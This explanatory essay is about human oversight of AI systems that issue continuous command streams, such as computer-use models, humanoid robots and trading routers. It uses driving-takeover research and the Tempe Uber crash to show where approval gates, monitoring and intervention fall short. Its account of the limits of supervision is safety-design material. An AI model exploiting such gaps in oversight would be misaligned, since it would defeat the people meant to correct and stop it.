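# Overseeing AI that acts continuously

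## Why continuous action leaves no point for approval

In continuous control, a system issues a stream of frequent commands, each too brief and too small for a person to approve on its own. Autopilots and factory robots have worked this way for decades. More recently, developers have trained large AI models to produce these streams for general work, such as moving a computer's cursor or a humanoid robot's joints. Trading firms run programs that do something similar with buy and sell orders.

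Many proposals for human oversight of AI rely on an approval gate, a point at which the system waits until a person permits its next action. Gates work well for an email assistant that drafts a reply to a supplier and waits for the user to edit and send it. The user can judge the draft because it is complete and in ordinary language. Little changes while the assistant waits, so a ten-minute delay does little harm. If the user refuses, no email goes out, which is a safe outcome.

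Most AI agents that operate computers still leave a point where a person could approve each action. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), which argues for the company's own faster design, describes the usual cycle: take a screenshot, have a language model reason about it, output a request such as "click the submit button", execute it, and repeat. A designer can add an approval step between the request and the click. The cycle is also slow. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed two standard test set-ups for such agents and found that both pause for two seconds after every action.

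That cycle is a control loop, in which a system repeatedly senses, chooses a command and carries it out. A gate stops being practical when the loop runs many times a second and the thing under control keeps moving between commands. Engineers use three phrases to describe the supervisor's role. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act without their permission, as with the email user; *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene; and *out of the loop* if the system acts with nobody in a position to intervene.

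### Three streams of commands

FDM-1 is a computer-use model from Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company. The company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the model takes in screen video at 30 frames a second and predicts the next action directly from the frames and actions so far. Each key press, key release and scroll event has its own token (the unit in which the model produces output). For the mouse, the developers split each frame's movement into horizontal and vertical parts, scale each part to the screen size, and sort it into one of 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. The model doesn't write out reasoning before it acts, and it doesn't make tool calls, the structured requests at which a conventional agent could stop for permission. It acts 11 milliseconds after the screen capture.

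*Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure, which makes humanoid robots, splits control into three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and any spoken or written instruction and sets goals. System 1 turns readings from cameras, touch sensors and the robot's own joints into target positions for the whole body, 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. In the company's main demonstration, the robot performs 61 separate actions to unload and reload a dishwasher in four minutes. At the stated rates, System 1 produces 48,000 sets of joint targets in that time, and System 0 produces 240,000 sets of actuator commands.

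An automated order router produces a different kind of stream. Suppose a fund wants to buy 500,000 shares. A single order of that size would push the price up, so the fund gives the router a *parent order* for the full amount, and the router splits it into many small *child orders*, choosing the size, venue and timing of each. At 200 shares each, that makes 2,500 child orders, which would go out about every 1.4 seconds if spread evenly over an hour. In practice, routers send, cancel and replace orders in bursts, within milliseconds, as prices move.

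### Why approving each command fails

Time is the obvious obstacle. Allow the reviewer one second per command, which is generous to the scheme, and the sums come out like this:

| Stream | Commands in one minute | Time to approve that minute |
|---|---|---|
| FDM-1, one per frame | 1,800 | 30 minutes |
| Helix 02, joint targets | 12,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Helix 02, actuator commands | 60,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

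Even a faster reviewer would be too slow to approve each action. In *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 27 people attempted a set of time-critical web tasks and computer games. In the games, they averaged 0.87 seconds between actions, and they were choosing their own moves without having to assess anyone else's. System 1 issues 174 sets of joint targets in that time.

Even with unlimited time to step through the stream one command at a time, a reviewer would not know what to approve. A typical FDM-1 command amounts to "move the pointer right by a small amount", and the pointer could be on its way to Save or to Delete. Standard Intelligence also trains the model to predict the position of the next click alongside each mouse movement. This prediction is the closest the stream comes to a statement of intent, but it gives a location without a reason for going there. A target angle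 for a robot's knee is no more informative. A child order for 200 shares looks the same whether the router is still filling a parent order or has failed to register that the parent order is complete. The second case is roughly the fault behind Knight Capital's losses in 2012. Harm in these systems mostly comes from sequences of commands, which a reviewer cannot see in a single command.

Moving the gate up to the layer that sets goals has limited benefit. In the first version of the robot model, which Figure's *Helix* describes in more detail, System 2 runs seven to nine times a second and passes its conclusions down as a single latent vector, a list of numbers that the two networks learned in training to use between themselves. With a gate there, the reviewer would have fewer items to check but couldn't read them.

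Waiting also does harm by itself. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 tasks in which things keep changing, such as winning a live auction under a price cap or steering a moving snake towards apples. When the tasks paused while the models computed, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of them. When the tasks kept running, at the same reasoning effort, Claude fell to 14% and Gemini to 24%. This delay came from the models' own computing time, not from human approval. But a reviewer's deliberation would add to that delay, and an auction closes at the same time whatever made the bid late. The tasks were also chosen for their time pressure, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about office work in general.

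To remove the effect of slow servers, the researchers also tried a simulated clock that advanced by the same amount for each token, whichever model generated it. Success recovered only to 30% for Claude and 34% for Gemini.

Waiting for approval can also disrupt the controller by putting it in conditions it wasn't trained on. FDM-1 was trained without lag, so Standard Intelligence worked hard to cut its delay to 11 milliseconds and keep conditions close to those in training. A half-second wait for approval would be about 45 times as long. Robots have the same problem. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out that pausing a robot while its model computes not only slows the robot but also changes how it moves, so the model has to handle motion unlike anything in its training data.

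Developers can train a model to expect a delay if the delay stays roughly constant. During training, for example, Figure offsets the inputs of its slow and fast layers by the delay that the deployed robot will have. This wouldn't work for human approval, because the time a person takes to respond varies. Nor would it solve the problem that the world keeps changing while the robot waits. Refusal was a safe default for the email, but it isn't for a walking robot, which falls over if halted in mid-stride. Even to stand still, a humanoid needs System 0 to keep issuing commands.

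Developers are working to make models respond faster. The models that Tang and colleagues tested include a new class, "decision models", which return a structured choice instead of generating text. One of these, Jev 1.13, responds in under a second, but it succeeded on all three attempts at only 8% of the tasks. The best model of any kind, GPT-6 Astra, managed 36%. So the case for supervising fast systems is strong, even though there is no point at which a person could approve their actions.

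### Could a person approve commands in batches?

A sensible objection is that a person could approve commands in batches, a second's or a minute's worth at a time, because digital control is never truly continuous. FDM-1 acts in frames and Helix in clock ticks, and discrete steps can be grouped.

Many robot models group their commands. Most of these are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The model predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands, from a single observation. Black and colleagues call the number of commands in the chunk the prediction horizon, $H$. The robot executes the first $s$ commands (the execution horizon, often about half of $H$) and then switches to a newer chunk.

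Big robot models produce commands in chunks because they are too slow to compute each command separately. The robot model π0 is meant to issue 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, but Black and colleagues note that one preparatory stage of its computation takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it "practically unattainable" to compute each chunk within one control step. So the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next.

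A chunk, then, is a natural thing to approve. The trouble is its length. Let $T$ be the span of the chunk in seconds, $\delta$ the time the model needs to compute it, and $h$ the time a person needs to approve it. When the approved chunk is ready, $\delta + h$ seconds have passed since the observation, and the robot must discard the commands meant for those seconds. What remains has to last until the next chunk arrives, which takes another $\delta + h$. Hence

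$$T - (\delta + h) \ge \delta + h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \ge 2(\delta + h).$$

Black and colleagues impose the same limit, but they count it in control steps and leave out the person's review time. The limit loosens slightly if the model computes the next chunk while the person examines the current one, but the person still has less than half the chunk's duration to examine it.

The chunks used in practice are short. In one robot experiment, *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) used chunks of 48 commands covering 0.8 seconds and started computing the next chunk after 24 commands, which leaves 0.4 seconds for computation, network delay and any approval combined. The widely used model π0.5 predicts 1.0 second of motion. A newer open-weight model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (September 2026), predicts 2.13 seconds. By the formula, the model and reviewer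 together then have a little over one second.

FLUX 3 Action predicts video jointly with the robot's movements, so in principle a designer could show a reviewer the predicted result of each chunk. This would partly make up for the lack of meaning in raw commands. But the video lasts 2.13 seconds, and by the time the reviewer has watched it at normal speed, the chunk has expired.

Longer chunks would give a reviewer more time, but the robot would be acting on older information. A reviewer who needs two seconds requires chunks of more than four, so the robot would always act on information two to four seconds old, or older. Black and colleagues say that a long execution horizon makes the robot less responsive to anything new. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) separates real-time execution, which only requires that a next command is always available, from reactivity.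 A robot can move smoothly while working from an out-of-date picture of the room, so smooth motion would not reveal the problem.

How much that matters depends on the surroundings. FDM-1 is a good example because its developers have shown it doing two very different jobs. In one, it shapes a gear in Blender, a 3D modelling program. Nothing in the file moves unless the model moves it, so a reviewer could inspect the gear between operations. If the computer is a virtual machine, an operator can also freeze it during the inspection or return it to an earlier snapshot. In the other job, after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 uses arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. The model makes the same kind of key presses in both jobs. A batch approved two seconds ago would still be suitable in Blender, but it may be useless on the street because a pedestrian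 could have stepped off the kerb since the approval.

Batch approval works when the scene doesn't change during the batch, the system can wait safely, and someone can describe the batch in terms people understand. Plans for whole tasks often meet the last condition better than chunks do. Figure gives "carry the bowls to the counter" as an instruction its robot can follow, and anyone can approve or refuse that. The 61 actions of the dishwasher task come about four seconds apart on average, so a supervisor could in theory approve them one by one if the robot stood and kept its balance while waiting for each approval.

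But approving a plan settles the goal and leaves the robot to choose how to reach it. In the dishwasher demonstration, the robot shut a drawer with its hip when its hands were full, and at another point it raised the dishwasher door with its foot. Both actions were harmless, but a person who had approved "close the drawer" would not have expected the robot to use its hip. That choice would matter a good deal if a toddler were standing beside the drawer.

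### What a person can still approve

A person has to give approval before the stream of actions starts, and the approval has to cover whatever the stream might contain. The person can approve the goal, which is the instruction to the robot or the fund's parent order with its quantity and deadline. Because the goal leaves the means open, the person also needs to approve bounds on the means. The first of three kinds of control, the *envelope*, sets these bounds. It is the set of states the system may enter or commands it may issue without asking, for instance a region the robot's arms must stay inside or a worst price the router may pay.

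How fast the system may act is a separate decision. A *rate limit* caps how many actions the system may take, or how much change it may make, in a given time. A thousand child orders may each be acceptable in size and price but together be ruinous if they all go out in the same second. Slowing the system down also gives a supervisor more time to notice that something is wrong, though the *Realtime-Bench* results indicate that slowness has its own drawbacks when the environment keeps changing.

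Finally, a person can settle in advance when the system must stop and who may stop it. An *escape hatch* is any way for a person to stop, pause or take over a running system. Figure's tests of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, included such a rule. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a Korean-language account of the company's results from September, reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were not in their training data. Whenever a person had to step in for safety, the testers ended the attempt and counted it as a failure.

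The people in those homes were on the loop for the robot's movements, and somebody had been in the loop for the choice of task. They were effectively out of the loop for its balance, which a layer like System 0 corrects faster than anyone could follow. One machine can have all three arrangements at once, at different layers, so saying that a system has "a human in the loop" means little unless we know which decisions wait for that human. A supervisor with a stop button is still out of the loop for any damage that happens before they can notice the trouble and press the button.

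## How long people take to notice trouble and intervene

Suppose a household robot is wiping a kitchen counter and its forearm begins to push a glass towards the edge. The supervisor has to notice the glass moving, understand that it will fall if the robot carries on, decide whether to stop the robot, and reach the stop button. Then the arm has to come to rest. *Intervention latency* is the whole of this time, from the first detectable sign of trouble until the person's intervention takes effect:

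$$L = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}}$$

The stages overlap, since a person can reach for the stop button while still working out what is wrong. It still helps to separate them, because delays in each have different causes and remedies. A supervisor who is reading email notices late. One who sees at once that the robot may hit the glass may still hesitate, because the robot might miss it and stopping would spoil the task. A heavy arm takes the same time to stop however alert the supervisor is.

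Most of the relevant measurements come from research on automated cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation drives. Then the car issues a *takeover request*, such as a chime or a seat vibration, or a hazard appears on the road. The researchers record the *takeover time*, which runs from the request or the hazard's appearance to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

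### What takeover times leave out

Takeover time can leave out the beginning and end of an intervention. If it is measured from a request to take over, it excludes any earlier time when the trouble was already detectable. It ends at the driver's first input, when the car has barely begun to respond. A car braking as hard as it can from 44 mph still needs about two seconds to stop, which is not much less than the average takeover time.

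Researchers also disagree about what counts as a driver's first input. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found that some researchers counted a steering-wheel turn of a quarter of a degree, while others required ten degrees. The most common threshold is two degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. Thirty of the papers measured the time until the driver switched the automation off. Only three measured the time until a lane change was complete, which comes closest to measuring when the intervention takes effect.

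Volunteers also have an advantage over real supervisors because they know that something is going to happen. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. The average times in these experiments make people look faster than they are. Many of the times come from drivers who had already practised, because 92 of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and the averages excluded drivers who never responded.

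### How quickly drivers take over

The 129 experiments had 4,556 participants in total and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. Zhang and colleagues found that these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This spread is between conditions, and individual drivers within each condition also varied.

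Drivers had very different tasks in the experiments near the two extremes. In one, they only had to brake when a large red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, the car displayed a 60-second countdown, and drivers took 19.8 seconds. Neither figure is a general "human reaction time", because a person's speed depends on the situation as much as on the person.

To separate the influences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, looked at correlations across all the experiments, and then fitted a statistical model that combined the two. The model's baseline is an urgent takeover with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver who is looking at something other than the road but not holding it. The table gives the model's estimate when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

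| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Partial automation, so that the driver must keep watching the road | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the request | 2.66 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

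The paired comparisons are better evidence of cause, because the experimenters changed one thing and held the rest constant. They show a longer delay for a handheld device, 1.33 seconds, but only 0.29 seconds for a visual task without one. Much of the delay apparently comes from moving the arms, since related work by the same group found that getting the hands back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. A supervisor with a phone in one hand and the stop button across the desk would face the same delay.

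People intervened 1.41 seconds faster when the request to intervene was a sound than when it was purely visual, and vibration had the same advantage, although five or fewer experiments support each figure. They intervened 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy.

Almost all of these results come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and results on real roads may differ considerably. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 papers, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. This doesn't prove that simulators slow people down,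 because the manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road closely as part of their job, and the two sets of data mix different kinds of event.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

Takeover times, the times drivers take to resume control from an automated car, are right-skewed. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take far longer, and an average doesn't show the late responses that lead to accidents. Liang and colleagues warn that designing around the mean will leave slower drivers without enough time to avoid a collision.

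An experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, shows most clearly how widely response times vary. Their paper, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, notes that earlier research had concentrated on urgent takeovers and neglected routine ones, such as a planned motorway exit. In the experiment, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and took control from the automation or gave it back (Claims Journal, 2017). They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the range as well as the average.

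Nothing in the experiment was urgent, so the 25.7 seconds shows how long someone can take to respond to a routine request when they have no reason to hurry, not how fast they could respond if they had to. A supervisor who sees a mild amber notice on a dashboard also has little reason to hurry, even if the fault behind the notice is serious.

A designer who checks only the average takeover time can approve a limit that is too short for some drivers. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues list one group of older drivers who were reading when the request came and took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for right-skewed data, about one driver in twelve would have needed more than seven seconds, and about one in a hundred more than ten. The situation was not urgent,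 so some of them could probably have been quicker.

Experiments of ordinary size cannot measure the rarest responses. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of drivers' response times rise together (correlation 0.82), so a condition that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers by more. They also note that an accident may come from a response beyond the 99.999th percentile, for instance when the driver is asleep. They say their analysis cannot establish how much time would be safe.

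### Why people take longer when they have longer

The *time budget* is the time from the request until the car would hit something or the automation would reach its limit. Longer budgets lead to slower takeovers. In the paired comparisons, drivers with the larger budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the four most common budgets:

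| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers used about half of the extra four seconds between the first row and the last, and the time left over still doubled.

Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation is that how fast people can intervene differs from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. This is sensible, so a slow takeover can be a good sign. It also limits what a test can prove, because people will take longer to respond to a fault that looks minor than they did in an urgent drill, and can act faster in an emergency than they did in a relaxed trial.

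The slowing eventually levels off. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. A newer statistical analysis of 51 studies also found that takeover times rose by only 1.8% for each extra second available. However, it found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times that were 36.7% longer, which conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' findings on urgency. Zhang's paired comparisons deserve more weight on this point because they changed only the available time, but the conflict is a reason not to treat any one figure as settled.

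### A quick takeover can be a poor one

Researchers measure *takeover quality*, which is how well the person controls the car after taking over, as well as takeover time, because a driver who responds within half a second of the request may still swerve into the next lane. Among the papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, common measures of quality were the smallest remaining time to a collision and how much the car wandered in its lane. Others used the maximum acceleration, since a car close to the limit of its tyres' grip becomes unstable.

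People tend to intervene quickly and roughly when they must act soon. Several of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled found hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental load. The analysis of 51 studies also linked shorter takeover times to harder acceleration, more wandering and a moderate increase in crash rates. Part of that link arises because people respond fastest when a crash is already close. Even so, training supervisors for speed alone would be a mistake.

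Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. In the journal version of their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse if the budget becomes unnecessarily long. They recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a modest buffer, but their curve is qualitative and gives no number for the best buffer. A plausible reason for the decline is that a driver who gets a request long before any danger is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

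A person supervising a robot could intervene quickly but badly, for example by cutting the power while the robot is carrying a pan of hot water, causing it to drop the pan. "Stopping, pausing and taking over safely" covers how to arrange the handover so that a hurried person does less damage.

### People who get no alert

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns people who received a signal. The driver had to notice the trouble unaided in only 34 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Supervisors of AI systems will often have to do the same, because the faults a system doesn't detect are among those that matter most.

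The classic argument that people are bad at noticing trouble and intervening comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about chemical plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Psychologists call this decline in attention the *vigilance decrement*. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for rare abnormalities, so an automatic audible alarm has to do it. But someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this problem,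 because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The half-hour figure may not apply to people supervising robots, because a moving robot gives them more to look at than a steady dial does. But a robot that nearly always succeeds rarely shows the faults its supervisor is watching for, and its movement on a screen could hold the supervisor's interest without making them better at spotting a wrong movement.

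Bainbridge also thought that an operator who did notice trouble would be poorly prepared to act. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine sense of how hard and when to act. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information. The process is probably also behaving abnormally, so the job needs more skill than usual.

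If a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more into account, the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge noted that for a person to follow the details, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. A model that issues a command with every video frame would have to give up most of its speed to do this.

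Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. A robot's balance controller might correct for a weakening knee joint so well that the supervisor sees no sign of trouble until the joint gives out and the robot falls. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, and to watch for unusual corrections as well as unusual results. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

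Later research identified a problem separate from the vigilance decrement, which comes from time spent watching. In *automation complacency*, people check an automated system too little because it has worked well so far. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied it in simulated industrial monitoring in 1993, and others have reported it in air traffic control and aviation crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviews this work in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and complacency is weaker when the monitoring task is simple.

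A more reliable system can be safer overall even if its supervisor gets bored and catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a robot makes a serious error in one run out of 100 and its supervisor catches 80% of them. In 10,000 runs, 20 errors get through. If the error rate falls to one in 1,000 and the bored supervisor catches only half, five get through. The public is safer, but the supervisor now stops five errors instead of 80. A designer who still assumes the supervisor catches 80% will expect only two errors to get through.

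### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car that belonged to Uber's automated driving group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. Because the car recorded its own processing and a camera recorded the operator, the NTSB was able to reconstruct what both were doing:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
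|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and predicts no collision | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Is looking down |
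| About 1 | Continues to hold back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had built in the one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During that second, the design relied on the operator to see the danger and intervene.

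The operator's response time in this crash varies greatly with the starting point, and only the time from the car's first detection of the pedestrian shows how the supervision performed. The operator took control almost 5.6 seconds after that detection, and the steering still had to take effect. The operator took control about one second after looking up and 0.18 seconds after the alert, the latter faster than any average in Zhang's 129 experiments.

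Earlier in the same trip, the car had sounded an alert because the automation was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later, an ordinary takeover time. The operator could respond to an alert, but before the crash the car gave none until the final fifth of a second.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond before the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away. The agency calculated that hard braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. That limit looks cautious, because it seems to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, which ignores that a car covers distance more slowly as it brakes. Stopping from 44 mph at the rate the police measured takes about 70 feet, so braking could have begun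 as late as roughly 2.6 seconds after the bend.

Drivers in Zhang's data who received no request to take over did so in 2.40 seconds on average. Judging by that figure, an attentive operator had a reasonable chance of stopping the car and a better chance of slowing it a great deal, though neither was certain.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Watching a programme is arguably a choice, however, whereas the vigilance decrement affects people who are trying to pay attention. The distinction matters for prevention because a camera can detect phone use but can't detect whether someone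 staring at the road has stopped taking it in.

Other facts support the NTSB's view that the arrangement made inattention more likely. The operator had driven this route in automated mode 73 times, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber recorded the operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The agency's list of contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency.

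### How much training, alerts and attention monitoring help

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition Bainbridge founded, argues against giving up on human supervisors, though her argument can sound like a reason to do so. It objects that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variability is indispensable, and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. For example, a supervisor may recognise a danger that no designer listed, such as a child hiding behind a curtain near the robot. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it helps only when they notice the danger in time, and it doesn't make them notice sooner.

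Practice has one of the larger measured effects on takeover time. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, a bigger gain than from having an alert at all. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of alert. Their one-second figure comes from repeating a takeover in the same session or a second one, so it is weak evidence that the effect of training lasts through months without trouble. Bainbridge suggested regular practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift or by using a simulator. For fast reactions, she specified a highly realistic simulator.

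The Tempe operator had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes. Training can teach people how to take over, but it may not keep them watching.

Better alerts help if the system recognises the trouble early enough. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had its manufacturer's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off to avoid conflicts with its own equipment. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and according to the NTSB, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who responded in 2.15 seconds, the model's baseline, would have had about a third of a second left to brake. A driver who took three seconds, as the operator had earlier in the trip, would have responded after the impact.

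Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, more than a second after the warning. With no action from the driver, it avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The braking did more good than the warning could have, which supports Bainbridge's view of very fast failures, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

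Attention monitoring addresses an earlier problem, whether anyone is looking. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The system alerts the driver immediately and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes begin to address the failings it found, but gave no figure for how many seconds they save. Such a system could have interrupted a 26.5-second glance, and probably the five-second one before the impact if its threshold was short enough. It would help less when someone is watching attentively but sees nothing wrong.

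Artificial faults are also often proposed as a way to keep people alert. Bainbridge agreed that more frequent signals might help vigilance, but she thought making the computer fail more often was a mistake because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

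### How far the driving results carry over

A driver taking over a car has advantages that most supervisors of AI lack. Drivers have usually practised for years, sit within reach of the controls, and can see the same road as the automation. A stationary lorry ahead is plainly dangerous, whereas a single pointer movement or small trade by an AI rarely looks wrong. People supervising an AI that operates a computer or trades are therefore likely to take longer to notice and understand a problem, and they may receive no request to take over.

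A supervisor may act faster than a driver, because a driver has to choose between braking and steering and then control a moving car, while a supervisor may have only one button to press. The 0.87-second response to the red stop sign is perhaps the closest driving equivalent to pressing a stop button at a clear, expected signal, but it would be a poor estimate of how long a supervisor takes to respond to a subtle fault in the second hour of a shift.

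The last stage, stopping the system, varies most between systems. A virtual machine can freeze almost at once, whereas a car needs two seconds and a walking robot may need several steps to reach a stable position. Even a fast stop can come too late, for example if the supervisor freezes the virtual machine just after the model has clicked "Send" on a message.

The driving results should be a better guide to what makes a robot's supervisor faster or slower than to how many seconds the supervisor will take. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about simulators, which may give the wrong exact times for real roads even where they correctly show what makes people faster or slower. It is reasonable to expect that a phone in the hand will slow a robot's supervisor and that a sound will work better than a light, but there is much less reason to expect either effect to be the same size as in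 driving.

A designer who has only the driving figures can use them to rule out arrangements that give supervisors too little time to intervene. If harm follows within half a second of the first visible sign, even the fastest average responses are too slow, and no plausible training will make them fast enough. If harm follows within five seconds, the reassuring published average doesn't show that supervisors will respond in time, because it describes drivers who mostly had an alert and often had practice, and it excludes those who never responded. To approve such an arrangement, the designer needs response times from the actual system, measured with supervisors who don't know when the fault will come. Timing should start when the fault first becomes detectable, and anyone who misses it should count as a failure.

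## Calculating whether a person can stop the harm in time

A supervisor protects people from a hazard only if the supervisor can stop the system before the harm becomes irreversible. Someone watching a kitchen robot may have enough time to stop it from putting plates in the wrong cupboard but too little to stop it from knocking over a kettle, so a designer has to do the calculation separately for each hazard.

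### The time test

Intervention latency ends when the intervention takes effect, which in this calculation means the moment the system starts to slow down or shut off. The time it then needs to halt is a separate quantity, because a braking arm does less harm per second than one at full speed. The test has six steps:

1. Name the hazard and decide when the harm becomes irreversible. For the kettle, that is when it tips past its balance point, a moment before the water spills.
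2. Identify the first sign of trouble that the supervisor could detect with the view and alarms they will actually have.
3. Estimate the time from that sign to the irreversible harm, $T_{\text{avail}}$, for the fastest plausible version of the fault.
4. Measure intervention latency from the same sign, over many people and trials, and take a high percentile, such as the 99th ($L_{99}$).
5. Estimate the time the system needs to halt, $T_{\text{halt}}$.
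6. Check whether

$$T_{\text{avail}} > L_{99} + T_{\text{halt}}.$$

If the time available is shorter than that sum, a person cannot be the safeguard for that hazard. The supervisor may still catch some cases, but the design has to be safe without their help. For example, the kettle might tip 1.5 seconds after the robot's elbow first touches it. Drivers who got no alert took 2.4 seconds on average just to begin responding, so this hazard fails the test even at the average response time.

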